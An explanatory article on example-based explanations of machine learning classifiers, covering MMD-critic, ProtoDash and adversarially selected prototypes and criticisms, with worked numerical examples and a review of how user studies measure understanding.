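# Can people understand prototypes and criticisms as explanations of machine learning models?

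## Prototypes, criticisms and ways to measure understanding

Prototypes and criticisms are examples that researchers show to people to explain a dataset, or a machine learning model that learned from it. A prototype is a typical example of a dataset or of one class in it. A criticism is a real example from a region of the data that the chosen prototypes represent badly. Both are example-based explanations, which contain no formulas, rules or scores. The models are mostly classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort photographs, texts or table rows into classes. A large classifier can have millions of parameters, and a person can learn almost nothing about how it sorts its inputs by reading them, so researchers look for explanations that are easier to read.

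In a collection of photographs of one dog breed, for example, most pictures show the animal standing or sitting, in colour, with its usual coat, and a few of these would make good prototypes. The collection also includes dogs in mid-leap, dogs in costumes and a few black-and-white prints. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!*, tried their selection method, MMD-critic, on two breeds from the ImageNet photo collection, and it selected these kinds of picture as criticisms. (Journal-club slides by Jitkrittum (2017), *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, reproduce the pictures.) A dog in a costume is still a good example of its breed. It is a criticism only relative to the chosen prototypes, so if a costumed dog were added to them, the next costumed dog might no longer qualify.

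Prototypes came before criticisms. In *Prototype selection for interpretable classification*, Bien and Tibshirani (2011) described them as a short list of representative samples from a dataset, meant for a specialist who has no time to look through thousands. Kim and colleagues argued that such a list leaves out too much. A person who sees only standing, full-colour dogs may conclude that the whole collection looks like that, and criticisms are meant to correct that impression.

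### Whole examples, neighbours and parts

In this literature, "prototype" can mean a whole example, such as an entire photograph or an entire row of a table, or a prototypical part, which is a piece of an example that a model compares with its input. *Overlooked and Underutilized* (Karolczak and Stefanowski, 2026) deliberately uses the word for both. For a picture of a bird, the part might be a patch that shows the beak. For a table, it would be a few columns with their values. The paper's example is a house with at least 250 square metres, within two kilometres of the centre, and built in 2020 or later, which together mean something like "luxury property". From here on, "prototype" means a whole example unless the text says "prototypical part".

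Prototypical parts are usually built into models that use them to make predictions. *Towards Abductive Latent Explanations* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues) defines these case-based reasoning networks as models that predict from the similarity between the input and prototypical parts of training samples. Whole-example prototypes more often come from a separate procedure, which picks them to describe an existing dataset or a model that does not use them to make predictions.

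Nearest-neighbour explanations also consist of whole examples, so they are easy to confuse with prototypes. They show the training examples most similar to the input whose prediction is being explained. If an app labels a photograph "Blenheim spaniel", its nearest-neighbour explanation would be the three or four training photographs most like that one. A different photograph would have different neighbours, but the prototypes of the breed would stay the same. Near neighbours can also be poor guides to the breed, since the nearest neighbour of a blurred black-and-white snapshot may well be another blurred black-and-white snapshot. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) therefore proposes choosing neighbours that represent their class well in addition to being close to the input.

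### Global and local explanations

An explanation can be global, covering a whole dataset or model and staying the same for every input, or local, covering one prediction. Burkart and Huber (2020), in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, and Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, both classify methods this way, and Bodria and colleagues classify MMD-critic as global. Nearest-neighbour explanations are local because they start from a particular input.

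Prototypes can also explain individual predictions. In a talk, Karolczak (2025) described both global and local uses. Globally, prototypes show what each class looks like to the model. Locally, they support explanations of the form "this input belongs to class A because it is more similar to this prototype than to that one". Such an explanation requires a specified measure of similarity, and the "because" is justified only if the model's output depends on that similarity. A case-based reasoning network is built so that it does, but for an ordinary classifier this is an assumption that needs checking.

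The most common local explanations are feature attributions, which use scores instead of examples. Each input feature, such as a word, an image patch or a table column, gets a score for its contribution to one prediction. For a model that predicts flu from a patient's record, "sneeze" and "headache" might get positive scores and "no fatigue" a negative one. LIME and SHAP are the usual methods for computing these scores.

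Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a simple model around one input. Given a photograph, LIME divides it into patches and makes many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the outputs. Then it fits a linear model that predicts those outputs from the presence or absence of each patch, and gives more weight to the copies that resemble the original. The weights of the linear model are the scores. Formally, LIME looks for

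$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\;\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the classifier, $g$ is a candidate simple model from the family $G$, $\pi_x$ determines how much a copy counts according to its closeness to the input $x$, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ in that neighbourhood, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity, so that the reader gets a handful of features and not hundreds.

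SHAP divides one prediction among the features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from a base value, the output one would expect without knowing any feature of the input, and account for the whole distance from there to the actual output:

$$f(x)=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i$$

Here $\phi_0$ is the base value and $\phi_i$ is the score of feature $i$. A feature's contribution can depend on which other features are already known, so SHAP averages it over every order in which the features could be revealed. In an invented example, a loan model has a base value of 50%, and an applicant has a high income and heavy debts. The expected output is 70% given only the income, 40% given only the debts, and 40% given both. If the income is revealed first, it adds 20 points and the debts then subtract 30. If the debts are revealed first, they subtract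 10 points and the income then adds nothing. The averages are +10 for income and −20 for debts, and 50 + 10 − 20 gives the model's output of 40%. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's scores have the same additive form, but its usual settings do not guarantee that they add up to the output.

### Three things a person might understand

Burkart and Huber note that writers on this subject often use "understanding", "interpreting" and "explaining" interchangeably. For prototypes and criticisms, the more important question is what the person is supposed to understand. It could be the data (what the classes look like and how much they vary), the model's general behaviour (what it outputs across the range of inputs it might receive), or the reason for a single prediction.

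A deliberately bad classifier built by Ribeiro and colleagues shows how far the first can differ from the other two. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, selected by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

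Suppose a person studies well-chosen prototypes from those 20 photographs. She learns what the wolves and huskies look like, and she may notice the snow. But the animals also differ in other ways, such as the face and coat, and the photographs fit a classifier that relies on the face just as well as one that relies on the snow. If she then sees a husky in a snowy field, she will reasonably expect the classifier to output "husky", but it outputs "wolf". She understands the data, but she is wrong about the model's behaviour and has no explanation for its output.

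Criticisms from the same 20 photographs would not help her, because a criticism is a real example from the dataset and the dataset contains no husky in snow. She would need to see the classifier's outputs on pictures from outside it. A feature attribution for the snowy husky would explain that one prediction by highlighting the snow, but it would not show that the classifier relies on snow in every picture. Ribeiro and colleagues note that a feature that matters for one input may not matter to the model overall, and vice versa.

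*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) offers a related scheme with three concepts: the task decision boundary (which inputs truly belong to which class), the model decision boundary (which inputs the model puts in which class) and model error (the inputs on which the two disagree). The first corresponds roughly to understanding the data and the second to understanding the model's general behaviour. The snowy husky is an example of model error. None of the three covers the reasons for a prediction. A person could draw both boundaries perfectly, and so know every mistake the classifier makes, without being able to say what in the picture led to any of those mistakes. Its authors knew of no quantitative behavioural measure of human understanding outside these three concepts, which suggests that experiments had mostly tested people's understanding of the reasons indirectly, if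 at all.

### How studies measure understanding

Some evaluations involve no people. Surrogate fidelity, for example, is the share of inputs on which a simpler stand-in for the model gives the same output. The measures below need participants, usually non-experts doing a simplified task, a setup Bodria and colleagues call human-grounded evaluation.

| Measure | What the participant does | What it tests |
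|---|---|---|
| Assignment task | Sees examples of several groups and says to which group a new item belongs | Understanding of the data |
| Forward simulation | Predicts what the model will output for a new input | Understanding of the model's general behaviour |
| Error detection | Judges whether a given model prediction is right or wrong | Ability to check one prediction, with or without the reason for it |
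| Response time | Answers while the experimenter times each question | Effort; none of the three kinds of understanding by itself |
| Self-rating | Scores the explanation, or his or her own understanding, on a scale | The participant's impression; none of the three directly |

Kim and colleagues used an assignment task in their 2016 pilot study. Each question showed six groups of one kind of animal, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and a new photograph to place in one of them. The right answer was the group to which the photograph really belonged, so the task did not test whether people could predict a classifier's output, although the study called a method interpretable if a user can "correctly and efficiently predict the method's results". If they had replaced the true groups with the classes that a classifier assigned, the same questions would have tested forward simulation.

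*ProtoTEx* (2022) tested forward simulation with a classifier that has built-in prototypes. Participants saw five training examples and predicted the model's decision on a five-point scale. Scores on any such task mean little without the rate expected from random guessing, which was 40% here because two of the points were positive, two negative and one neutral.

A second baseline is the score someone would get by knowing the true classes but nothing about the model. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023) asked people about a neural network that sorted Boston homes into three price classes with 93% accuracy. Someone who named the true class every time would match that network on 93% of inputs without knowing anything about it. Forward simulation therefore separates understanding of the model from understanding of the data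 only if the test includes inputs on which the model is wrong. In a trial run, participants had tended to read their own ideas about labels such as "crime rate" into the explanations, so Jalali and colleagues renamed the five features F1 to F5 for the main study. They also asked which two features had the most influence on a class, which comes closer than forward simulation to testing whether people understand the reasons behind a prediction.

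Error detection has the opposite weakness, because participants can score well using only their knowledge of the subject. Anyone who knows dogs can see that "wolf" is the wrong label for a husky, without seeing an explanation or knowing that the model relied on the snow. Testing participants who lack that knowledge is more informative, because they have to rely on the examples. Even so, they may learn from the examples what a husky looks like and catch the error without learning why the model made it.

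Response time is informative only alongside accuracy, because a fast answer is no use if it is wrong. An explanation that lets people answer in half the time is an improvement if they are right as often as before.

Self-ratings are easy to collect and remain common. In the user study of *ProDG* (2026), a method that generates its prototype images, participants scored from 1 to 5 how similar a generated prototype looked to the input image and how well the prototypes in a row went together. Karolczak and Stefanowski object that evaluations in this field rely too often on user satisfaction rather than on how well people perform a task. Similarity ratings are useful because a part that nobody can see in the picture will not explain much. But a participant can give the top score for similarity without knowing what the model would output for the next image. The *ProDG* study also included a question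 with a right answer. Participants saw two explanations, one that started from the classes the model had activated most strongly and one that started from random classes, and chose the one that better matched the input image. This tests whether the explanation carries information about the class, so it is closer to an assignment task than to forward simulation.

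## How the examples are chosen, and why they leave single predictions unexplained

People learn from prototypes and criticisms by looking at the examples, so it matters what information is used to select them. MMD-critic needs a dataset and a way to measure how similar two examples are, but it does not need a model. Kim and colleagues present it as an aid to understanding "complex data distributions", and it works just as well on photographs even if nobody has trained a classifier on them.

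In MMD-critic, criticisms are data points that the small set of prototypes represents poorly, and a classifier may still classify them correctly. One NIPS reviewer summarised the paper as a method for finding "examples of where a model performs badly", a misreading that the word "criticism" makes easy. Kim and colleagues took the word from Bayesian model criticism, in which statisticians look for data that a statistical model fits poorly. MMD-critic uses the prototypes in place of the statistical model.

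### Selecting the prototypes

The measure of similarity is a kernel, a function that takes two examples and returns a number. For their experiments on handwritten digits, Kim and colleagues used the Gaussian kernel:

$$k(x,y)=\exp\left(-\gamma\lVert x-y\rVert^2\right)$$

It equals 1 for two identical examples and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows, and $\gamma$ determines how fast it falls. For a photograph, $x$ is a long list of numbers, either the raw pixels or values that a neural network computes from them.

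By the method's standard, prototypes are good if they are distributed in the same way as the data. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far they are from this. Take a function that assigns a number to every example, average it over the whole dataset, average it again over the prototypes, and compare the two averages. The MMD is the largest gap that any function from a certain family, which the kernel defines, can produce. Szabó (2017), in journal-club slides on the method, derives a formula for its square that contains nothing except kernel values. With $n$ data points $x_i$ and $m$ prototypes $z_j$, it is

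$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j=1}^{n}k(x_i,x_j)-\frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}k(x_i,z_j)+\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j=1}^{m}k(z_i,z_j)$$

The first term is the average similarity within the dataset, which is the same for any choice of prototypes. The middle term lowers the discrepancy when the prototypes resemble many data points, and the last term raises it when the prototypes resemble one another. Jitkrittum calls these two terms "relevancy" and "redundancy". Ten nearly identical pictures of a standing dog would have high relevancy, but their redundancy would raise the discrepancy.

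A large dataset has too many possible sets of prototypes to compare them all. There are more than $10^{33}$ ways to pick 10 examples from 10,000, for instance. MMD-critic therefore picks prototypes one at a time. It tries every example as the first prototype and keeps the one that gives the lowest discrepancy. Then it tries every remaining example as the second prototype alongside the first, and continues this way until it has the number the user asked for. Picking 10 prototypes from 10,000 examples takes fewer than 100,000 trials.

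Kim and colleagues prove that this greedy search reaches at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible value of the objective, provided the kernel meets strict conditions. According to Szabó, if the kernel has a maximum of 1, the similarity between two different examples may be at most $1/(n^3+2n^2-2n-3)$, which is about one billionth for a dataset of 1,000 examples. A Gaussian kernel satisfies this if $\gamma$ is large enough, but then practically no two examples count as similar, and all sets of the same size get practically the same score. The greedy search may still work well with a more useful kernel, but the proof does not cover that case.

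### Selecting the criticisms

The function that produces the largest gap between the two averages is useful in its own right, because it shows where the prototypes and the data differ. Up to a constant factor, it is the witness function:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}k(x,x_i)-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}k(x,z_j)$$

This is the mean similarity of $x$ to the data minus its mean similarity to the prototypes. It is positive where the prototypes give too little weight to a region, for example in a cluster that has no prototype. It is negative where they give a region too much weight. Both are failures of representation, so MMD-critic looks for examples with a large $|f(x)|$, whatever the sign. It selects the set $C$ of criticisms that maximises

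$$\sum_{x\in C}|f(x)|+\log\det K_C$$

where $K_C$ is the table of similarities among the criticisms themselves. Without the second term, the method might select three almost identical pictures from the same neglected corner of the dataset. For two criticisms with similarity $s$, the determinant is $1-s^2$. If $s$ is 0.1, the logarithm is about −0.01 and makes hardly any difference. If $s$ is 0.99, it is about −3.9, which outweighs anything the pair could gain from the first term, because $|f|$ cannot exceed 1 with a Gaussian kernel. The search is greedy again and leaves out the examples that are already prototypes.

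Another reviewer objected that this step looks like outlier detection, and that Kim and colleagues had not compared it with any outlier-detection algorithm. Kim and colleagues say that their criticisms of the handwritten digits capture outliers, but the witness function does not single out isolated examples. An example that resembles no other has a mean similarity of $1/n$ to the data, all from its similarity to itself, and practically none to the prototypes. In a dataset of 1,000 examples, its $|f|$ is about 0.001. If the same dataset contains a tight cluster of 100 examples without a prototype, $|f|$ can reach about 0.1 for each of them, although an outlier detector would normally not flag them.

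### A worked example with four points

In an invented example, the data are the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 6, and the user asks for one prototype and one criticism. The kernel $k(x,y)=\exp(-(x-y)^2)$ measures the similarity between two points. It is 0.368 for 0 and 1 and for 1 and 2, 0.018 for 0 and 2, and almost zero for 6 and any other point.

The average similarity over all sixteen pairs, including each point's similarity of 1 to itself, is 0.344. If the point 1 is the prototype, its mean similarity to the data is (0.368 + 1 + 0.368 + 0)/4 = 0.434, and the squared discrepancy is 0.344 − 2 × 0.434 + 1 = 0.476. The same calculation for the other points gives the following results.

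| Point | Mean similarity to the data | Squared discrepancy if this point is the prototype | $f$ when 1 is the prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.347 | 0.651 | −0.021 |
| 1 | 0.434 | 0.476 | −0.566 |
| 2 | 0.347 | 0.651 | −0.021 |
| 6 | 0.250 | 0.844 | 0.250 |

The prototype is 1, because it has the lowest discrepancy. It also has the largest $|f|$ in the table, but a prototype cannot be a criticism. Among the other three points, 6 has by far the largest $|f|$, so it is the criticism. A single isolated point can score this high only because the dataset is so small. (With only one criticism, the log-determinant term is zero.)

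This result depends on settings the user has to choose. If the user asks for two prototypes, the greedy search selects 1 and then 6, and the squared discrepancy falls to 0.160. The criticism is now either 0 or 2, which tie at $f=0.163$. So whether 6 is a criticism or a prototype depends on how many prototypes the user asks for.

The choice of kernel can also turn an ordinary point into a criticism. With $\gamma=0.01$ instead of 1, all four points count as similar, with kernel values of about 0.70 or more. If the user again asks for one prototype and one criticism, the prototype is 2 and the criticism is 1, which lies between two neighbours. Someone who sees 1 presented as badly represented would learn something false about the data. Kim and colleagues left the effect of the kernel to future work.

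### Prototypes with weights

MMD-critic treats all its prototypes as equally important, although one of them may stand for thousands of similar examples and another for a handful. Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi (2017), in *ProtoDash*, give each prototype a weight that cannot be negative. Their method maximises

$$l(w)=w^{T}\mu-\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^{T}Kw$$

where $\mu_j$ is the mean similarity of candidate $j$ to the data, $K$ contains the similarities among the candidates, and $w$ contains the weights. Maximising $l$ amounts to minimising the squared discrepancy with the weights in place of the equal shares $1/m$.

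At each step, ProtoDash calculates $\mu_j-\sum_i K_{ji}w_i$ for every candidate, adds the candidate with the highest value as a prototype, and recalculates all the weights. This quantity is the witness function that MMD-critic uses to choose criticisms, but with weighted prototypes. For the four points (with $\gamma=1$), ProtoDash first selects 1 and gives it a weight of 0.434. The remaining values are then 0.187 for 0 and 2 and 0.25 for 6, so it selects 6 next and gives it a weight of 0.25. Gurumoorthy and colleagues describe criticisms as the examples farthest from the prototypes or with the least weight. By the weight criterion, 6 is the criticism here too.

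Point 1 gets more weight than point 6 because it has close neighbours in the data. The weights don't depend on any classifier, so they don't show how important a point is to one.

ProtoDash accepts any symmetric positive definite kernel, without MMD-critic's special conditions, but the guarantee for its greedy search is weaker. It can also select examples from one dataset to represent another. In a test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Gurumoorthy and colleagues gradually changed the target dataset until it contained only a single digit. As they did, ProtoDash selected more examples of that digit and gave them more weight. The target could even be a single input. With a Gaussian kernel, the first selected example would then be the candidate most similar to that input, which is a nearest-neighbour explanation.

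### Two classifiers with the same explanation

Suppose two classifiers label the four points. Classifier A outputs "high" for numbers above 1.5 and "low" for the rest, and classifier B does the same with a threshold of 4. A person sees the prototype 1 and the criticism 6, each with the classifier's output next to it. Both classifiers output "low" for 1 and "high" for 6, so the two explanations are identical. But A outputs "high" for 2 and B outputs "low", so the person cannot use the explanation to work out why either classifier gave its output for 2.

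The examples do narrow down the possibilities. A person who knows that the classifier has a single threshold can infer that the threshold lies between 1 and 6. If they guess the midpoint, 3.5, they will predict B's output for 2 correctly but get A's wrong. Such guesses could score decently in forward simulation, but they rely on assumptions about classifiers that the person already had.

More examples would narrow the range further. If the set also contained 2, the person would see that A's output for it is "high" and know that the threshold lies between 1 and 2. But she could not distinguish a threshold of 1.1 from one of 1.9, so she could not predict A's output for a new input such as 1.7.

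Prototypes are not well suited to locating a threshold, because they are typical of the data and a classifier's output often changes among untypical cases. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) used MMD-critic's prototypes to represent classes of handwritten digits and doodles. Counterfactual explanations show how an input would have to differ for a model to give another output. Many algorithms look for the smallest such change, so they produce images just across the decision boundary. Delaney and colleagues note that these images are much less likely to be representative of their new class. A highly representative image will therefore seldom show where the boundary is.

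Sometimes even the whole dataset would not be enough to explain a prediction. If each of the four points had a second feature that always equalled the first, the data would be (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and (6, 6), and MMD-critic would still select (1, 1) as the prototype and (6, 6) as the criticism. Suppose one classifier uses only the first feature and another uses only the second, both with a threshold of 4. They agree on every point in the dataset, so no selection from it could show which feature each classifier uses, but they give opposite outputs for a new input such as (6, 1). The wolves and huskies example has the same problem, because snow and species always went together in the training photographs. LIME would distinguish between the two classifiers even at (6, 6), because it changes the features separately.

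The examples leave single predictions unexplained for three separate reasons, and fixing one would not fix the others. First, MMD-critic selects them without running the model. Second, the person gets the same examples whichever input she asks about, so one pair has to explain both A's "low" at 0 and its "high" at 2. Third, each example is shown whole, so a photograph of a wolf includes ears, fur and snow without indicating which of them affected the output.

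### Making the selection depend on the model

Some methods do use the model when they select examples. The smallest change is to compare examples by the values they produce inside the model. In their experiment with dog pictures, Kim and colleagues described each image by 2,048 numbers from a neural network instead of by its pixels. This uses the model if that network is also the one being explained. Xplique, a software library for explanation methods, offers this option in its *MMDCritic* tool. The user supplies a model and names one of its layers, and the program compares examples by their values in that layer.

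Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, object that MMD-critic makes only indirect use of the classifier even then. Their objection holds, for instance, when two networks are identical up to the layer in question and differ after it. MMD-critic will select the same examples for both, even if their outputs differ for half of all inputs.

Choosing examples by predicted label makes the choice depend on the rest of the network as well. *A generic explainability architecture for explaining text machine learning models* (Robeer, 2021) presents a software package that offers global explanations for either the true labels or the predicted ones, and lists MMD-critic among the package's global methods. For a spam filter, prototypes chosen by true label would be typical spam messages, while prototypes chosen by predicted label would be typical of the messages the filter marks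 as spam. If the second set includes a newsletter or an invoice, the user has found a kind of error the filter is likely to make.

Kim and colleagues' "local" kernel could do the same job. It sets the similarity between examples with different labels to zero, and one could feed it the model's labels instead of the true ones. (The name is unfortunate, since this kernel has nothing to do with local explanations.)

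Stock and Cisse go further and select examples by how easily the classifier's output changes. They use adversarial examples, which are inputs with alterations too small for a person to notice that nevertheless make a classifier go wrong. Their attack proceeds in steps:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x\,\ell(g(x_t),y)\right)$$

Here $g$ is the classifier, $y$ is the correct class and $\ell$ measures the classifier's error. Each step moves every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the error. The prototypes are images that the classifier still gets right after ten steps, and the criticisms are images that it gets wrong after one. Stock and Cisse also tried a simpler rule, which takes images with confident predictions (a probability above 0.9, for example) as prototypes and images with unconfident ones (below 0.1) as criticisms. In an assignment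 task, people did somewhat better with the adversarially selected examples than with those selected by MMD-critic.

On a number line, how easily an output can be changed depends only on the distance to the threshold. The criticisms would be the points closest to the threshold, which are 1 and 2 for classifier A and 2 and 6 for classifier B. The two classifiers therefore get different criticisms, with one on each side of the threshold in both cases. This makes the method better than MMD-critic for understanding a model's general behaviour.

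Stock and Cisse used prototypes and criticisms to look for biases in ResNet-101, an image classifier that predates today's models by years. They inspected some of the prototypes and criticisms for the class "basketball". In the training images, 53% showed at least one black person and 55% showed at least one white person. Among the prototypes, the figures were 78% and 44%. Among the criticisms, they were about 20% and 90%.

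This suggested that the network associated black people with basketball. To check, Stock and Cisse collected pairs of similar pictures from the internet that differed most visibly in the people's skin colour. The network labelled every picture with a black person as "basketball" and gave the others different labels. Stock and Cisse chose the pairs themselves and don't report a total, so the check shows that the bias exists but can't show how common it is.

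The prototypes and criticisms gave them a hypothesis about the network's general behaviour. To find out what mattered in a particular picture, they had to use another method, LIME. When they applied it to one correctly classified basketball photograph, the most important patches showed the player's jersey and skin. The set of prototypes and criticisms would have been the same for any basketball photograph.

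### Using the nearest prototype to explain one prediction

The obvious way to make prototypes local is to show only the one closest to the input. Xplique supports both global and local prototypes. Its example computes five prototypes for a whole dataset, then returns the one nearest each input as that input's "local prototype". Among other methods, Bodria and colleagues list ProtoDash as global, Tree Space Prototypes as local, and Bien and Tibshirani's prototype selection as both.

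Different inputs can now have different explanations, which removes one of the obstacles. It remains to check whether the model's outputs follow the similarity to the prototypes. One can test part of this by turning the similarity into a classifier. The nearest-prototype rule gives each input the label of its most similar prototype:

$$\hat{y}(x)=y_{i^*},\qquad i^*=\arg\max_{i\in S}k(x,x_i)$$

where $S$ is the set of prototypes and $y_i$ is the label of prototype $i$. Kim and colleagues used this rule to evaluate MMD-critic on the USPS collection of handwritten digits. Its error rate was similar to or lower than the rates for rival selection methods, and it fell especially fast with the first few prototypes. The labels in this test were the true digits, so the result shows that the prototypes summarise the data well. There was no other model for them to explain.

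Surrogate fidelity is the share of points on which the nearest-prototype rule agrees with the model, when each prototype is labeled with the model's output. If the user asks for two prototypes from the four points, MMD-critic selects 1 and 6. The rule then outputs "low" for numbers below 3.5 and "high" for numbers above it. It agrees with classifier B on all four points, a fidelity of 100%, and with classifier A on every point except 2, a fidelity of 75%. Anyone who asked why A outputs "high" for 2 would see the prototype 1, labeled "low".

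The 100% depends heavily on which inputs are used for the test. B's threshold is 4 and the rule's is 3.5, so they disagree on an input of 3.8. If new inputs were spread evenly from 0 to 6, the rule's fidelity would be about 92% for B and 67% for A. On the prototypes themselves, fidelity is always 100%, because each is its own nearest prototype. Bodria and colleagues describe a common version of the measure that compares the surrogate and the model on the surrogate's own training instances, where the two may well agree more often than on new inputs.

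High average agreement can also hide the failures that matter most. Suppose the model and a rule with true labels are each right on 90% of inputs. They can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they must agree on at least 80%. The other 20% may include every input the model gets wrong. A person who wants to know why the model made a mistake would then always see a prototype that supports the correct answer.

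Fidelity should be better if the program looks for the nearest prototype inside the model. Many classifiers end with a linear layer, which calculates the score for class $c$ as $s_c(x)=w_c\cdot h(x)+b_c$ from the values $h(x)$ in the layer before. For an input $x$ and a prototype $p$, it follows that

$$|s_c(x)-s_c(p)|\le\lVert w_c\rVert\,\lVert h(x)-h(p)\rVert$$

If the two are close enough in that layer, their scores must be nearly the same. Their outputs can still differ, because a tiny difference in score is enough to change the output near a decision boundary. The bound is also of little use if the nearest prototype is far away, which is likely when five prototypes have to cover an entire dataset.

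The nearest-prototype rule can match a classifier's output without showing what that output depends on. For example, if the classifier that separates wolves from huskies by the snow is given a new photograph of a wolf in a snowy field, the nearest prototype is probably another wolf in the snow. The rule and the classifier both output "wolf", so the measure of fidelity shows no problem. But a person who compares the two photographs will see similar muzzles, fur and snow, and may well conclude that the classifier recognises the muzzle.

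Recent work tries to fill this gap by marking the important features. *This part looks alike this* (2025) highlights the most important features in both the input and its prototype, and also uses feature importance to select the prototypes. According to the paper, researchers had previously treated the two separately. *Alike Parts* (2026) also takes a feature-informed approach to local and global prototype explanations. Marking features addresses the right problem because it shows people which of the many similarities to look at. *This part looks alike this* leaves it to future research to test whether the marks help people understand a model's decisions.

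## Why examples are thought to be self-explanatory, and what users say

If people could see for themselves what matters in an example, nobody would need to mark its important features. In their 2026 position paper on explaining models of tabular data, Karolczak and Stefanowski collect good reasons to think that people often can. These reasons come from psychology, not from their own experiments. They argue that researchers in this area rely too heavily on feature attributions and neglect prototypes, including prototypical parts.

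### The cognitive argument

Eleanor Rosch's theory of categorisation, from the 1970s, holds that people classify a thing by comparing it with a typical member of the category. To decide whether an animal is a bird, they compare it with something like a robin rather than checking which side of a boundary it falls on. Machine learning classifiers, however, usually work with boundaries. A person shown the boundary, or the weights that define it, has to turn it into a picture of a case before she can use it, which Karolczak and Stefanowski call a "translation tax". A prototype needs no such translation because it is already a case. They add that doctors also diagnose by comparing patients with a mental picture of how a disease typically looks. If the model doesn't give people a typical case, they will imagine one, and may get it wrong.

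Comparison is also fast. Karolczak and Stefanowski use Daniel Kahneman's distinction between System 1 thinking, which is quick and intuitive, and System 2 thinking, which is slow. A shopper uses System 1 to recognise a favourite brand by its colour and System 2 to work out the price per ounce. Matching a case to a familiar example needs only System 1, but weighing a list of feature scores against one another needs System 2, and people who find this too laborious may give up and accept the prediction. Prototypes should therefore suit someone who has to skim hundreds of predictions and pick out a few for closer inspection.

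One worry is that quick, intuitive judgement leads people to accept wrong predictions. Karolczak and Stefanowski reply that a bad prototype interrupts this kind of judgement. Suppose a loan officer sees that the model's prototypical part for "high risk" is a range of applicant ID numbers combined with a time of day. This clashes with her own idea of a risky borrower, so she stops skimming and starts checking. Other researchers have reduced people's overreliance on AI with deliberate interruptions called cognitive forcing functions. Karolczak and Stefanowski argue that prototypes have this effect naturally, but they cite no experiment that shows it.

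### Where the argument runs into trouble

Rosch's theory is about how people sort things into their own categories. Someone who looks at a prototype to understand a model must instead work out how the model sorts things. If the model does not use the similarities that the person notices, as with the wolves and the snow, the comparison will feel easy but give the person the wrong idea of how the model works.

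The argument about mismatches works only if the model's flaw makes a prototype look odd. Most people picture a wolf in the snow, so the snow classifier's prototypes would not make anyone suspicious. In Stock and Cisse's basketball example, no single photograph could have revealed the problem, because the clue was the share of prototypes that showed a black person, which nobody notices without counting.

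Wide tables cause a more basic problem. People recognise the subject of a photograph almost at once, even if it has a million pixels, but Karolczak and Stefanowski point out that nobody can take in a table row with 500 columns that way. People have to read the row value by value, and their working memory holds only about seven items. Comparing one input with one prototype would mean reading 1,000 values, or 3,000 with five prototypes.

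Karolczak and Stefanowski propose using prototypical parts, which contain only a few columns each. But they say that no existing network can discover such parts in tables by itself across different domains. Their own attempt depends on the reference ranges of medical laboratory tests. The kind of prototype that best fits their argument therefore does not yet exist in a general form for large tables.

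Comparing examples also takes some knowledge of the subject. A cardiologist looking at two heartbeat traces knows which bumps matter, but most other people don't. Someone who doesn't know what a typical arrhythmia looks like also can't tell when a prototype is strange. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, remark that very few studies had considered whether people's understanding of an explanation depends on how well they know the domain.

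Even experts can't tell from a whole example which of its features the model used. Microsoft's design guidance on example-based explanations warns against a related problem, using similarity criteria that mean nothing to the user, and against showing too many or too few examples. Karolczak and Stefanowski worry about showing too many. Many methods assign a fixed number of prototypes to each class, so with ten per class, a classifier with 100 classes would have 1,000 prototypes, too many for anyone to look through.

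Karolczak and Stefanowski advocate prototypes, but they write that the claimed cognitive benefits "remain largely unproven in applied, high-stress settings". They want experiments that measure whether an explanation makes people suspicious when the model is wrong. They also warn that prototypes viewed in isolation may oversimplify a complicated decision boundary. In the interfaces they propose, a person would start with a prototype and move on to feature attributions if something looked wrong.

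### Which explanations people prefer

Karolczak and Stefanowski cite a user study as evidence that people do better with examples. They say participants consistently preferred examples to feature attributions and understood them better, but the study measured only preference, and the preference was not consistent.

In *How Can I Explain This to You?*, Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020) trained four neural networks to classify small photographs, tweets (as positive or negative), spoken keywords and recordings of heartbeats. In each question, they showed paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk an input, the network's prediction and two explanations of it, and asked them to choose the better explanation. After removing careless respondents, they had 4,970 choices from 455 people.

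Jeyakumar and colleagues compared six methods. One showed the nearest training examples, measured by the network's internal values. The others were LIME, SHAP, Anchor (which looks for a few features that are enough to fix the prediction), and saliency maps and Grad-CAM++, which both use the network's internal calculations to highlight the parts of the input that most affect the output. The table shows how often people chose each method when it was one of the two offered, so 50% means no preference. The researchers left out combinations of method and data that they could not easily get to work.

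| Method | Photographs | Tweets | Spoken words | Heartbeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest training examples | 89.6% | 43.7% | 70.9% | 84.8% |
| LIME | 47.7% | 70.4% | – | – |
| SHAP | 33.7% | 59.9% | 34.7% | 32.8% |
| Anchor | 38.9% | 25.8% | – | – |
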